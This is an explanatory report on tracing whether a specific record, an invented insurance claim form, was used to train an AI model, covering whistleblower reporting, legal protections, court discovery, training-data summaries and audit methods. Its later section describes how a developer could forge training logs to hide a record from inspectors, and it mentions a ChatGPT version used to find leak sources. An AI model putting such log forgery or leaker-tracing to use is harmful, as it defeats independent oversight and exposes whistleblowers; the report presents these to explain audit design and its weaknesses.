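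The most direct way to test whether a text caused a model's behavior is to retrain the model without that text and compare the results. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for their larger reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, and one comparison might not be enough, since training runs also differ by chance. Influence functions require less computing. They estimate each example's effect from the changes it would make to the model's parameters, but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

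Causes are easier to find in the smaller datasets that developers use after pre-training. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes. For broader abilities, researchers can look for types of text instead of single documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that linked a model's social reasoning to writing with a lot of dialogue. A claims firm might therefore get a convincing answer about the effect of insurance forms in general, but not about the effect of form 845210.

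### What is hard, what nobody recorded and what companies keep private

When a company says that it can't trace a record, it could mean any of several things. The table applies this to form 845210.

| Question | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| How did the form change the model's parameters? | Technically hard |
| Which rule removed the form, if one did? | Easy to record, but often nobody does |
| Which data files did the training run read? | Known when the run started, but rarely published |
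| Did another developer's model learn from answers based on the form? | Each company has only part of the record, and neither may disclose it |

Recording what the filters did to each document takes little storage. A 128-bit hash of the document takes 16 bytes, and one more byte could store the reason for removing it. Doing this for all 252.6 billion web pages at the start of Olmo 3's pipeline would take about 4.3 terabytes, roughly an eighth of the size of the cleaned web text. Someone with an exact copy of a page's extracted text could then find out what happened to it. Matching an edited copy would require a fingerprint that tolerates changes to the text.

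A training run can't start until somebody has told the software where to find its data. A developer's claim that it never had a list of data files, or run manifest, is therefore much less plausible than a claim that it no longer has the list or won't release it.

Developers can also be open about models released now. *Introducing Olmicro*, published by Ai2 on 30 November 2026, announces five small models with their training data, code and 1,707 versions saved during training. Ai2 relies heavily on public text, whereas a commercial developer may have contracts and personal records that it can't publish. That is a good reason not to publish the clerk's forms, but it doesn't prevent the developer from searching its own files for them.

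## Reporting the evidence and obtaining the missing records

A developer could search its own files for the clerk's forms, but it has little reason to do so for a stranger. An outside whistleblower does better by taking a modest, checkable account to someone with the power to demand records.

An outsider usually has to establish that the training happened before arguing about whether it was lawful. Copyright Alliance's *AI Whistleblowers*, a set of profiles by a group that speaks for copyright owners, describes two insiders who resigned over the use of copyrighted work without permission: Suchir Balaji, who gathered and organised internet data for training at OpenAI, and Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team at Stability AI. Both knew from their jobs that the training had happened, so they argued about whether it was lawful.

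### Preparing the report

1. Separate what the whistleblower saw from what they inferred. "Exported to AI supplier" is something the clerk saw, and "they're training on it" is an inference. A colleague's remark needs a third heading, with a note of how the colleague knew.
2. Name the last link in the chain that the evidence establishes.
3. List the innocent explanations.
4. Preserve the records that the whistleblower lawfully holds, with dates and context.
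5. Take legal advice before sending anything to anyone, and before copying anything if there is doubt about the right to keep it.
6. Choose a recipient who can obtain the next missing record.

People tend to skip the third step because it feels like arguing the other side's case. But it also produces a list of records to ask for. In the invented case, the clerk's list might look like this:

| Innocent explanation | Record that would support it |
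|---|---|
| The supplier runs a search tool for the firm's own staff | The firm's order for the tool, and the tool's settings |
| The supplier used old forms to test a software update | A test report that lists the forms |
| The supplier trained a private model for the firm | The training job's file list, and a list of the accounts that can use the model |
| The supplier stored the forms and did nothing else | Access logs with no reads after the files arrived |

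More than one explanation can be true at once. An order for a search tool would make the transfers look much more ordinary, but the supplier could still have trained on the same files.

The clerk can preserve evidence without taking any claim forms home. If the clerk notes that form 845210 left in batch 0914 on 15 September at 02:00:04, an investigator will know exactly which row to ask for. A private copy of the form would add little, would expose the claimant, and could break privacy law. The note should also give the screen where the clerk saw the entry, the date, and the names of other people who can open it.

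The firm keeps transfer log entries for only 90 days, so the entry for that form will disappear around 14 December. A written request to preserve the logs may therefore be more urgent than the report. The clerk may want a lawyer to send it, since the firm will also learn from it that somebody is asking questions.

Outten & Golden's *The Inherent Risks of AI* (2025), advice from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, warns them against pasting their story or documents into a public chatbot. The provider may store the text, and a court may order the provider to hand it over. Conversations with a lawyer are generally privileged, and exceptions to confidentiality rules let a potential whistleblower show a lawyer many kinds of company information. The firm has an interest in recommending lawyers, but talking to a lawyer does carry more legal protection than using a public chatbot.

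Outten & Golden also tell clients to write the account in their own words, even if it comes out messy. A chatbot's rewrite can sound robotic and damage the writer's credibility. Worse, in a case about training data, it can turn an accurate statement into an unsupported one by changing "exported to" into "used to train".

### Wording at three strengths

The clerk could describe the same events in three ways. The first version reports only what the records establish:

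> Our system marked claim form 845210 as exported to the AI supplier on 15 September. Over the year, the supplier's system acknowledged 1,199,400 of the 1,200,000 forms we sent. I have not seen what the supplier did with them.

The second adds a suspicion and the reasons for it:

> I suspect that the supplier trained software on some of these forms. The contract lets it use de-identified forms to improve its form-reading software, and the forms still have claimants' names on them when we send them. The supplier may only have tested its software on them. Its job records would show whether it used them for training or only for testing.

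The third is an allegation:

> The supplier trained its model on our claim forms without removing the claimants' names.

The clerk can't support the third version. Supporting it would require a run manifest that traces back to the firm's export files and a check of whether the names were still in the prepared text. A signed statement from an engineer who ran the training job would be a good start.

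For most recipients, the second version is at least as useful as the third. It gives a regulator the reason it needs to ask questions and identifies the record to request. The third version is easy for the supplier to deny. If the supplier only tested its software on the forms, it could truthfully say that it trained on none of them, and it might never be asked why it was testing on files full of names.

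### A fake whistleblower on Reddit

Readers have good reason to be suspicious of anonymous accusations. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a viral post alleging fraud at a food delivery app. The poster used a new account named Trowaway_whistleblow, claimed to be a software engineer about to leave the company, and didn't name the app. When the journalist followed up, the poster supplied AI-generated evidence.

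Convincing documents are now very easy to fake, so a screenshot is only as good as the record it can be checked against. The Reddit post named no company, so readers had no one to ask. The clerk's note is much less exciting, but anyone with access to the firm's system could confirm or disprove it within minutes. A genuine whistleblower should expect a careful journalist to check the evidence, and should provide the details needed to do so.

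### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | Records it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The supplying company | Its own logs, and the recipient's records if the contract has an audit right | It may be at fault itself |
| Privacy authority | In the EU, any information it needs to investigate, including the personal data | Properly anonymised data is outside its remit |
| Consumer regulator | In the US, documents and testimony that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands | It needs a deceptive or unfair practice |
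| Securities regulator | Company records and testimony | The matter has to concern investors |
| AI regulator | In the EU, documents and model access from developers of general-purpose models | It enforces the AI Act, not private contracts |
| Court | Records from both sides, and from other companies by subpoena | Somebody with a legal claim has to sue |
| Journalist | Whatever sources and companies choose to provide | It has no power to compel |

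The clerk's evidence shows only that the supplier received the forms, so the records of what happened next belong to the supplier. The firm can get them most directly by using its right to inspect the supplier each year. Going to the firm first makes sense if its managers seem not to know what the supplier does with the forms, but much less sense if they negotiated the "service improvement" clause and were paid for agreeing to it.

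A privacy authority is a good place to take the clerk's concern about names, because it can act on a transfer of personal data that had no proper legal basis even if nobody trained a model. The FTC has dealt with training directly. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app it accused of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. Everalbum had used some of those photos to develop its face recognition software, and the settlement required it to delete the models as well as the photos. The case was based on what the company had told its customers, so dated copies of the privacy policy are useful evidence for a customer who suspects something similar.

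A securities regulator is worth approaching only if a company has told investors something that the records contradict, such as "we do not train on client data". The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts tips from people who never worked for the company, including anonymous tips submitted through a lawyer. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. Evidence that a developer's public training summary left out a whole kind of source would clearly fall within the office's responsibilities.

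People with concerns about AI companies often go to journalists, even though journalists can't compel anyone to disclose anything. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, covers sixteen cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026. In most of them, the concerns became public mainly through the press. A story can also prompt a company to answer questions, as when OpenAI partly answered questions about Project Lily.

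One of those cases came from workers in roles close to a labeller's. More than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI described users asking its chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material. Figures from the US clearing house for such material made their accounts more credible. xAI had filed no reports there in 2024, while other companies had filed about 67,000 related to AI. An outsider with a data complaint can look for a similar record held outside the company.

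AIWI credits these disclosures with large effects, including a French police raid on xAI's offices days after a newspaper story, but the timing alone doesn't show that the story caused the raid. Anonymous sources can also be identified. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, then gave it news articles to find out who had seen the leaked information. If a clerk quotes a batch number that only four people can see, the company can narrow its search to those four.

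### What a personal-data access request can reach

The people described in the records can sometimes get answers that the clerk can't. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask any organisation that decides how personal data is used whether it holds data about them, and get a copy. The organisation must also tell them why it uses the data, how long it plans to keep it, the recipients, and any available information about where it got the data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a person who asks for the recipients' names is normally entitled to them, not just to a description such as "IT companies".

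The claimant behind form 845210 could use each answer to work out whom to ask next. The first request goes to the insurer, because a claims-processing firm usually handles data on an insurer's behalf and would pass the request on anyway. If the insurer names the AI supplier, the claimant asks the supplier what data it holds and who else has received it. If the supplier names a developer, the claimant asks the developer next. The clerk can't make these requests for the claimant without authority, but could probably ask the firm for data about their own work, such as the entry times stored under their user name. That could help a clerk who has lost access to the system.

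Organisations have a month to reply, and can take two more for complicated requests. If a claimant writes on 1 December, the firm could delete the September log before its reply is due, so the claimant should also ask the firm to keep the relevant entries.

Access requests work best for the early links. If the supplier has replaced the claimant's name with a code, it may say it can no longer tell which form is theirs. The claimant can then give the record number, which helps only if the supplier kept it. A training file that still contains the claimant's name is personal data, so a thorough reply could reveal that the developer had prepared the form for training. But Article 15 doesn't entitle anyone to a run manifest, and "we found no data about you" may mean that the company searched only its customer database, so it's worth asking which systems the search covered.

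California residents have a similar right, but a business can generally answer with categories of recipients instead of names, so the answer may not identify even the first company that received the data.

### Who has protection from retaliation

Most AI-specific laws were written with a developer's own engineers in mind. The clearest example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It protects only employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. An earlier version also covered contractors, but a bill analysis from the California Legislature lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments.

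The law's subject matter is also narrow. It covers breaches of the act itself and dangers from "catastrophic risk", which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Misused insurance forms fall far below that threshold. The law helps people inside large developers by requiring an anonymous reporting channel and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), monthly updates to the person who reported, but the clerk, the labeller and the website operator can't use any of these provisions.

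Older state laws may help them more. Sayidali and colleagues describe these laws as patchy, with most protecting only reports of legal violations. Section 740 of New York's labour law is broader than most. It covers many independent contractors as well as employees, and reports of dangers to public health or safety as well as breaches of law. A contract clerk in New York who reasonably believes that the firm is breaking a privacy law is therefore in a better position than one in a state that protects only employees.

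#### The proposed federal act

The U.S. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go much further for contractors, but it was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the Senate on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Anyone planning to rely on these protections would need to check the defence bill's final text first.

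The original U.S. Senate text already covers current and former independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them. The Senate text also applies to any business that pays for work, so the clerk's firm would count even though it doesn't develop AI. The remedies include getting the job back and receiving double back pay, and no contract could waive them or force the worker into arbitration first.

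The bill leaves some gaps for outsiders:

- It protects reports of "AI violations", meaning breaches of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A supplier that breaks its contract with a claims firm has done neither, unless the same conduct also breaches a federal law, such as the health-privacy rule.
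- It defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work done for that same someone. Many labellers receive their pay from an agency and do the work for another company. A court would have to decide whether either one counts.
- Protected recipients are regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and certain people at the worker's own employer. The list doesn't include journalists, or the AI supplier's compliance office.
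- It protects only "lawful" acts, so a worker who broke into a system to get the evidence could not rely on it.

The bill does not protect customers and website operators because they are not employees. A company can still retaliate by closing their accounts or suing them.

A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, includes protections for employees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, the restriction could affect California's law.

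#### Trade-secret immunity

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code already protects outsiders, because it applies to any "individual," including contractors and people who never worked for the company. An individual isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section also protects disclosures in court filings made under seal.

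The immunity probably applies if the clerk gives the contract's "service improvement" clause to a regulator in confidence. It doesn't cover disclosures to a reporter or public posts, such as on Reddit. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material or stop an employer from firing someone.

#### The EU directive

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is the most generous of these laws to outsiders. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed contractors, former staff, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. A labeller two companies away from the developer can therefore qualify. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and they stay protected if an honest report turns out to be mistaken. If the employer then acts against the reporter, it has to prove it did so for another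 reason.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The directive's original coverage of data protection breaches may matter more to the clerk. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive generally protects public disclosure only after an official report has failed to produce suitable action in time, or where there is an urgent danger to the public, a risk of retaliation or little prospect that the authorities will deal with the breach.

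Customers and website operators fall outside the directive too, unless they learned of the breach through work.

### What courts have made developers disclose

Lawsuits have produced much better evidence than leaks. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Discovery showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

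The court's findings also distinguished acquiring a book from training on it, which accusers usually treat as the same thing. Anthropic had picked subsets of its library for training and had kept other copies that it did not plan to train on. A title on the download list was therefore strong evidence that Anthropic had received the book, but weaker evidence that it had trained on it. The $1.5 billion settlement paid about $3,000 a book for roughly 480,000 titles. Eligibility depended on the downloads and on copyright registration, so an author didn't have to show that any model had learned from the book.

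The New York Times' case against OpenAI shows how slow it can be to obtain these records. The newspaper sued in December 2023 with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, and OpenAI later let the newspaper's lawyers search training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased some of the lawyers' search results. They recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and original names, so the lawyers could no longer use them to work out where OpenAI had copied the articles, which is the most important evidence in this kind of case. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

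The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. These conversations can show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles to users. They are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI trained on, since ChatGPT may have retrieved the articles while answering. The order also supports the lawyers' warning about confiding in a chatbot, because it required OpenAI to hand over users' conversations.

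The training claim in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in the English High Court, failed over where the training took place, which isn't a link in the chain. Stability accepted that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. But copyright law applies country by country, and Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It dropped the claim near the end of the trial in June 2025. In November the judge rejected Getty's remaining copyright argument, that the model itself was an infringing copy, and found only limited trademark infringement.

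As Getty's experience shows, a whistleblower could prove all six links and still choose a court that can't act on the evidence because the training computers were in another country. The location of the training run therefore belongs on the list of missing records.

### Proposals to presume use

Some European politicians want to spare copyright owners much of this effort. A French bill that senators filed in December 2025 and debated in 2026 would have courts presume that an AI system had used a protected work if anything about the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could then try to prove otherwise. The European Parliament's March 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI also calls for a rebuttable presumption, but ties it to developers' transparency duties, so a developer that failed to disclose its sources would have to prove that it hadn't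 used the work. The resolution is a non-binding request to the European Commission.

The main argument for a presumption is that the developer has the records. The owner of a work can rarely prove more than that it was sent, while the developer has had the list of files since the training run started. A presumption would also give developers a stronger reason to keep that list. At the moment, a developer with poor records may do better in court than one with good records.

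Developers can reply that they would have to prove a negative. Even an honest developer with a complete file list can't easily rule out a copy that came from another site. Disclosing the list could also expose trade secrets and private contracts, although a court can limit who sees it. Small developers that build on other people's datasets would have the most trouble, because they never had the earlier records.

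How strong the first sign has to be matters a lot. The membership test in the earlier worked example flagged 50 documents that were used in training and 90 that were not. If each flag were enough, the developer would have to disprove use for all 140 documents, and it would be right about 90 of them. An engineer with good data lineage records might do this in an afternoon, but a developer without them could lose all 140 disputes, including the 90 in which it was right. A long extracted passage or a planted marker would be a much fairer trigger, since either rarely appears by chance.

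The burden could be harsh for records made before any such law, because a developer may already have deleted the files it would need. Applying the presumption only to models trained after the law takes effect would solve most of that problem, but it would not help resolve today's disputes.

Neither proposal would help the clerk much, because both concern copyright. A claimant's two sentences about a burst pipe may not qualify for copyright, and the firm probably doesn't own any copyright in them.

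## What access would verify a provenance claim

If courts presumed that a developer had used a record, the developer would have to prove otherwise, and somebody would have to check the proof. Developers already publish claims about their training data, but most are too general to check. Testing a specific claim takes access that outsiders rarely get.

### What developers publish now

The EU's training summaries are the most detailed provenance claims that many developers make. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search in January 2026 found only five. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, had reached 80 by early December. Enforcement began in August, which probably prompted many developers to publish.

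AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, got an A and an A+. AIAL devised the grading scheme and wants fuller disclosure, so the grades reflect its own view of a good summary, but anyone can check the omissions it describes. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers named Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, without giving the version. A website owner who knew the version could look for their own pages in it. No developer had listed the websites its own crawler visited, although the template asks for them.

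Private data gets even less detail, because developers may describe some private datasets only "in a general manner", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A phrase like "business documents from third parties" could cover a million claim forms, so a summary might not mention insurance even if the developer used insurance records.

The AI Office can now order corrections, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that the Commission can act on complaints and that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AIAL lists 46 models that seem to lack a required summary and, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. That count is preliminary. For example, OpenAI published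 a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be allowed if Sol is built on Luna.

California's AB 2013 has required similar statements since 1 January 2026. Developers must give a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether it contains personal information. They may give the number of data points as a general range. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably go through California's unfair competition law. The AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing in part that it exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend it. The clerk could learn from a statement under this law that a developer had bought data containing personal information, but probably not that the data came from a claims firm.

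Promises to business customers are much more specific. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on customers' content. A customer can sue over a broken promise, and a regulator can treat one as deception. But neither company publishes records that would let a customer confirm it kept the promise. Each promise also covers only the company that made it, so if the clerk's supplier sends forms to OpenAI through a business account, OpenAI's promise doesn't stop the supplier from training its own model on them.

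### The access each claim needs

For each claim, the table lists the least access an independent inspector would need to confirm it and one way the inspector could still be wrong.

| Claim | Minimum access | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We received the file" | Intake records with the date, size and hash, matched to the sender's copy | The developer may hold other copies from elsewhere |
| "We prepared it" | Data lineage from that file to the cleaned text, and the cleaned text itself | The lineage may skip a step |
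| "We selected it" | The run manifest, and a way to search the files it lists | Somebody may have changed the list before the run |
| "We trained on it" | The manifest, the training code, the log of updates, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | The log may be false |
| "It trained the released model" | All of the above, and an unbroken series of checkpoints leading to the released parameters | The chatbot may run a different version |
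| "We never used it" | All of the above for every relevant run, and a search for altered copies | The list of runs may be incomplete |

An inspector with the code can run form 845210, the water-damage claim, through the same cleaning steps and see whether a filter rejects it. This works for rules about length or symbols, but checking whether the software would discard the form as a duplicate also requires the rest of the dataset.

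Interviews help an inspector find records. An engineer may know that the insurance data was in a folder with an unrelated name, which a search for "claims" would miss. The inspector should then ask to see the folder, because an engineer's memory of which files went into a training run two years ago is much weaker evidence than the run's manifest.

### Why "never used" is the hardest claim

A single matching record can refute a claim that data was "never used", but confirming the claim means ruling out every way the record could have reached a model. Developers train far more models than they release. Ai2, for example, trained many small models just to choose the data mixture for Olmo 3. If a developer tried out the clerk's forms in a small model and then rejected them, "we never trained on those forms" would be false, even though the released model wasn't trained on them.

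The inspector also has to examine any models that generated training text for the released model, as OpenAI's models did for Olmo 3. Another company may hold the records for those models.

A developer could leave a training run off the list it gives the inspector. Comparing the disclosed runs with the total computing the developer used would expose a large hidden run, but a run on the clerk's 300 million tokens alone would be too small to detect. Logs from the software that starts jobs on the developer's computers are more useful, because they can list even small runs and the files each one opened.

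Finally, the inspector needs proof that the manifest belongs to the released model. Otherwise a developer that trained two similar models, one with the forms and one without, could release the first and show the manifest for the second. If the developer recorded a hash of each checkpoint at the time of saving, the inspector can follow the series to the final parameters. Anyone who downloads the model can then compare its hash with the last one recorded. For a chatbot, the inspector must also check which parameters are on the company's servers.

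Because of these difficulties, a narrower claim is often more valuable. "No file derived from this firm's deliveries was in the run that produced this model" covers less than "we never used your data", but an inspector could check it.

### Searching instead of sampling

An inspector who gets into the training data might be tempted to read a random sample. Suppose that the 84,000 forms left in the earlier invented example are somewhere among 10 billion documents. That is one document in about 119,000. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is:

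1 − (1 − 84,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.08

An inspector would miss the forms about 92 times in 100, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the forms were in the data should still think the chance is about 48 percent after hearing that the sample was clean.

A bigger sample of about 357,000 documents would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one form from the group, and software could scan that many quickly. But the same sample would have only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of including form 845210. To determine whether that form is present, the inspector must search all 10 billion documents, which an index like the one behind OLMoTrace makes practical.

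A search for exact wording can miss text that was altered before training. If the supplier replaced names with codes, the inspector should search for the claimant's description of the leak, which de-identification may not have changed. To find near-copies, the inspector needs fingerprints that still match after small edits. If another model has rewritten the text, the inspector can look for an unusual combination of facts, such as a burst pipe, a piano and a date in March.

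The inspector should also test the search. The developer could take 100 documents that everyone agrees are in the data, put copies through the same de-identification and rewriting, and add them to a copy of the index. If the search finds 95 of them but none of the clerk's forms, that is good evidence that the forms aren't in the data. If it finds only 10, failing to find the forms is very weak evidence. The test documents should resemble claim forms, since a search that works on news articles may fail on short forms full of standard wording.

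### How a false training log could leave out a record

So far the inspector has relied on the developer's files being genuine. A dishonest developer could delete a line from the manifest. The inspector might catch this by re-running part of the training, because a model trained on different text should end up with different parameters.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how to get around that check. A model learns from a small batch of examples at a time, and a detailed log lists each batch and the parameters after each update. For each update whose batch contained the unwanted record, the forger draws 200 batches without it, calculates how each would have changed the parameters, and writes the one that most closely matches the real change into the log.

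An inspector who re-runs the update with the substitute batch gets almost the same parameters. Inspectors have to allow for small differences because training on different chips gives slightly different results, and the forged update can fall within that allowance.

Kong and colleagues forged training logs for small image-recognition models to show that a developer could deny the result of a membership test, even a correct one. Each forged log described how the model could have come about without a particular record. They counted a forgery as successful if it led to nearly the same model and membership tests returned the same results for both. Forgery worked for at least 98.8 percent of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8 percent in a set of small photographs.

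The method fails for outliers, because no other batch changes the parameters in the same way. But insurance forms resemble each other closely, so a forger could replace one water-damage claim with another fairly easily, which would weaken the clerk's evidence. A letter to the insurer in rhyming verse would be much harder to replace.

The experiments used models with at most 5.75 million parameters, so they don't show that the same trick works on a language model a thousand times larger. The trick also depends on the inspector accepting a near match. If a developer makes every chip add numbers in a fixed order, as Donaghy and colleagues did when training OPEN-1B, the inspector can demand exactly the same parameters, and a merely similar batch would fail.

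### Committing to the data before training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure that prevents a forger from choosing batches afterwards.

1. **Fix the data.** The developer computes a hash of every document, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result. This gives a single number, the seed: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r). Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is the random number.
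2. **Let the seed set the order.** The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one comma in one document produces a different seed and a completely different order.
3. **Save checkpoints.** The developer stores the model at regular intervals. In the main experiment this was every 1,000 updates.
4. **Hand over the transcript.** The inspector receives the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and confirms the starting parameters and the order.
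5. **Test for fresh memories.** A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The inspector takes a small share of the documents, such as 1 percent, and checks that each one becomes easier to predict at the checkpoint where the order says it should.
6. **Re-run parts of the training.** The inspector picks some stretches between checkpoints, including any with an odd jump in the parameters, repeats them, and compares the results.

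If a forger removes one claim form, the seed changes, and the new data order no longer matches the checkpoints. The forger can't choose substitute batches either, because the seed determines which documents go into each one. Choi and colleagues say this rules out the kind of forgery Kong and colleagues described.

If the developer also deposited the seed and a hash of each checkpoint with a third party during training, an inspector could be sure that nobody had assembled the transcript after a complaint arrived. The sealed record for a planted marker works the same way.

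For the memory test, the inspector subtracts the model's error on the document from its average error on documents held out of training, and looks for a jump in the result. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and on models from the Pythia family with up to 1 billion. They also simulated several ways to cheat, such as joining the start of one training run to the end of another or inventing checkpoints in between. The memory test exposed both of these, because the fake checkpoints lacked this jump for the documents that supposedly came just before them. The new tests used about 1.3 percent as much computing as the training itself, not counting any re-running.

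#### Where the procedure falls short

The memory test can only check documents that the developer has declared. If a developer secretly adds others, the inspector has to detect them by re-running the stretch of training that used them. In the GPT-2 experiment, re-running a stretch revealed additions equal to 5 percent of its data. Choi and colleagues state that the method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

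The clerk's forms would be a very small part of the training data. The smaller of Ai2's two main Olmo 3 models took about 1.4 million updates of 4.2 million tokens each. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates would divide that training into 1,400 stretches. If all 84,000 forms were in one stretch, they would make up 0.5 percent of it, and an inspector who reran 14 randomly chosen stretches would have a 1 percent chance of including it. If the forms were spread evenly, each stretch would contain about 60 of them among 4.2 billion tokens, and ordinary differences between chips would probably hide their effect.

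Exactly repeatable training would reverse this, because an honest re-run would have to give identical parameters. Even 60 undeclared forms would then cause a mismatch, and if they were spread evenly through training, any stretch the inspector chose to re-run would expose them. But the developer has to make training repeatable from the start, and the inspector needs hardware that can reproduce it.

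The procedure also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains in practice environments. The model generates much of its own data during training, so nobody can list that data in advance. A developer could still commit to the files in the simulated office and the code that runs it, but that would be a weaker check.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Re-running training is expensive and requires handing over secrets, but secure hardware could avoid both. Some recent chips have a protected mode in which even the computer's owner can't alter the program unnoticed. The chip signs a statement that identifies the code that ran, and the code can record hashes of the data it read and the parameters it produced. An inspector who trusts the chip's maker could check the signatures without repeating the training.

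Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and each exchange must be encrypted in this mode. A 2025 paper from the University of Southern California, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that updates on just four protected Nvidia chips took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for some models. No developer would accept that for a frontier model. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them at close to full speed, which would make protected training far more realistic. But a developer that wanted to hide a run could still use ordinary chips.

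Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. The developer's software produces a short mathematical proof that the published parameters came from applying the stated training steps to data with a stated hash, and anyone can check it without seeing the data. Choi and colleagues dismissed this approach in 2023 as impractically slow. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes per update to prove the training of an image model with 10 million parameters, and about 130 milliseconds to check the proof. At that speed, proving 1.4 million updates would take 40 years, and Olmo 3's smaller model has about 700 times as many parameters and uses much larger batches. For now, such proofs are more realistic for a small final stage of fine-tuning.

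Both methods firmly link a manifest to a model, which ordinary records often don't. But like a hash, neither shows whose records the files contain.

### The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, both companies agreed to let outside safety researchers work inside them. These researchers might seem well placed to check a provenance claim.

A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls employee-like access at Anthropic. This includes company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, including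 customer data and details of its model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Access like this could easily extend to training data, but METR's published work hasn't addressed where training text comes from. For its first big assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

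That assessment also shows how much a reader may have to take on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A provenance inspector would probably face similar redactions, because rivals would like to know a developer's mixture of training data.

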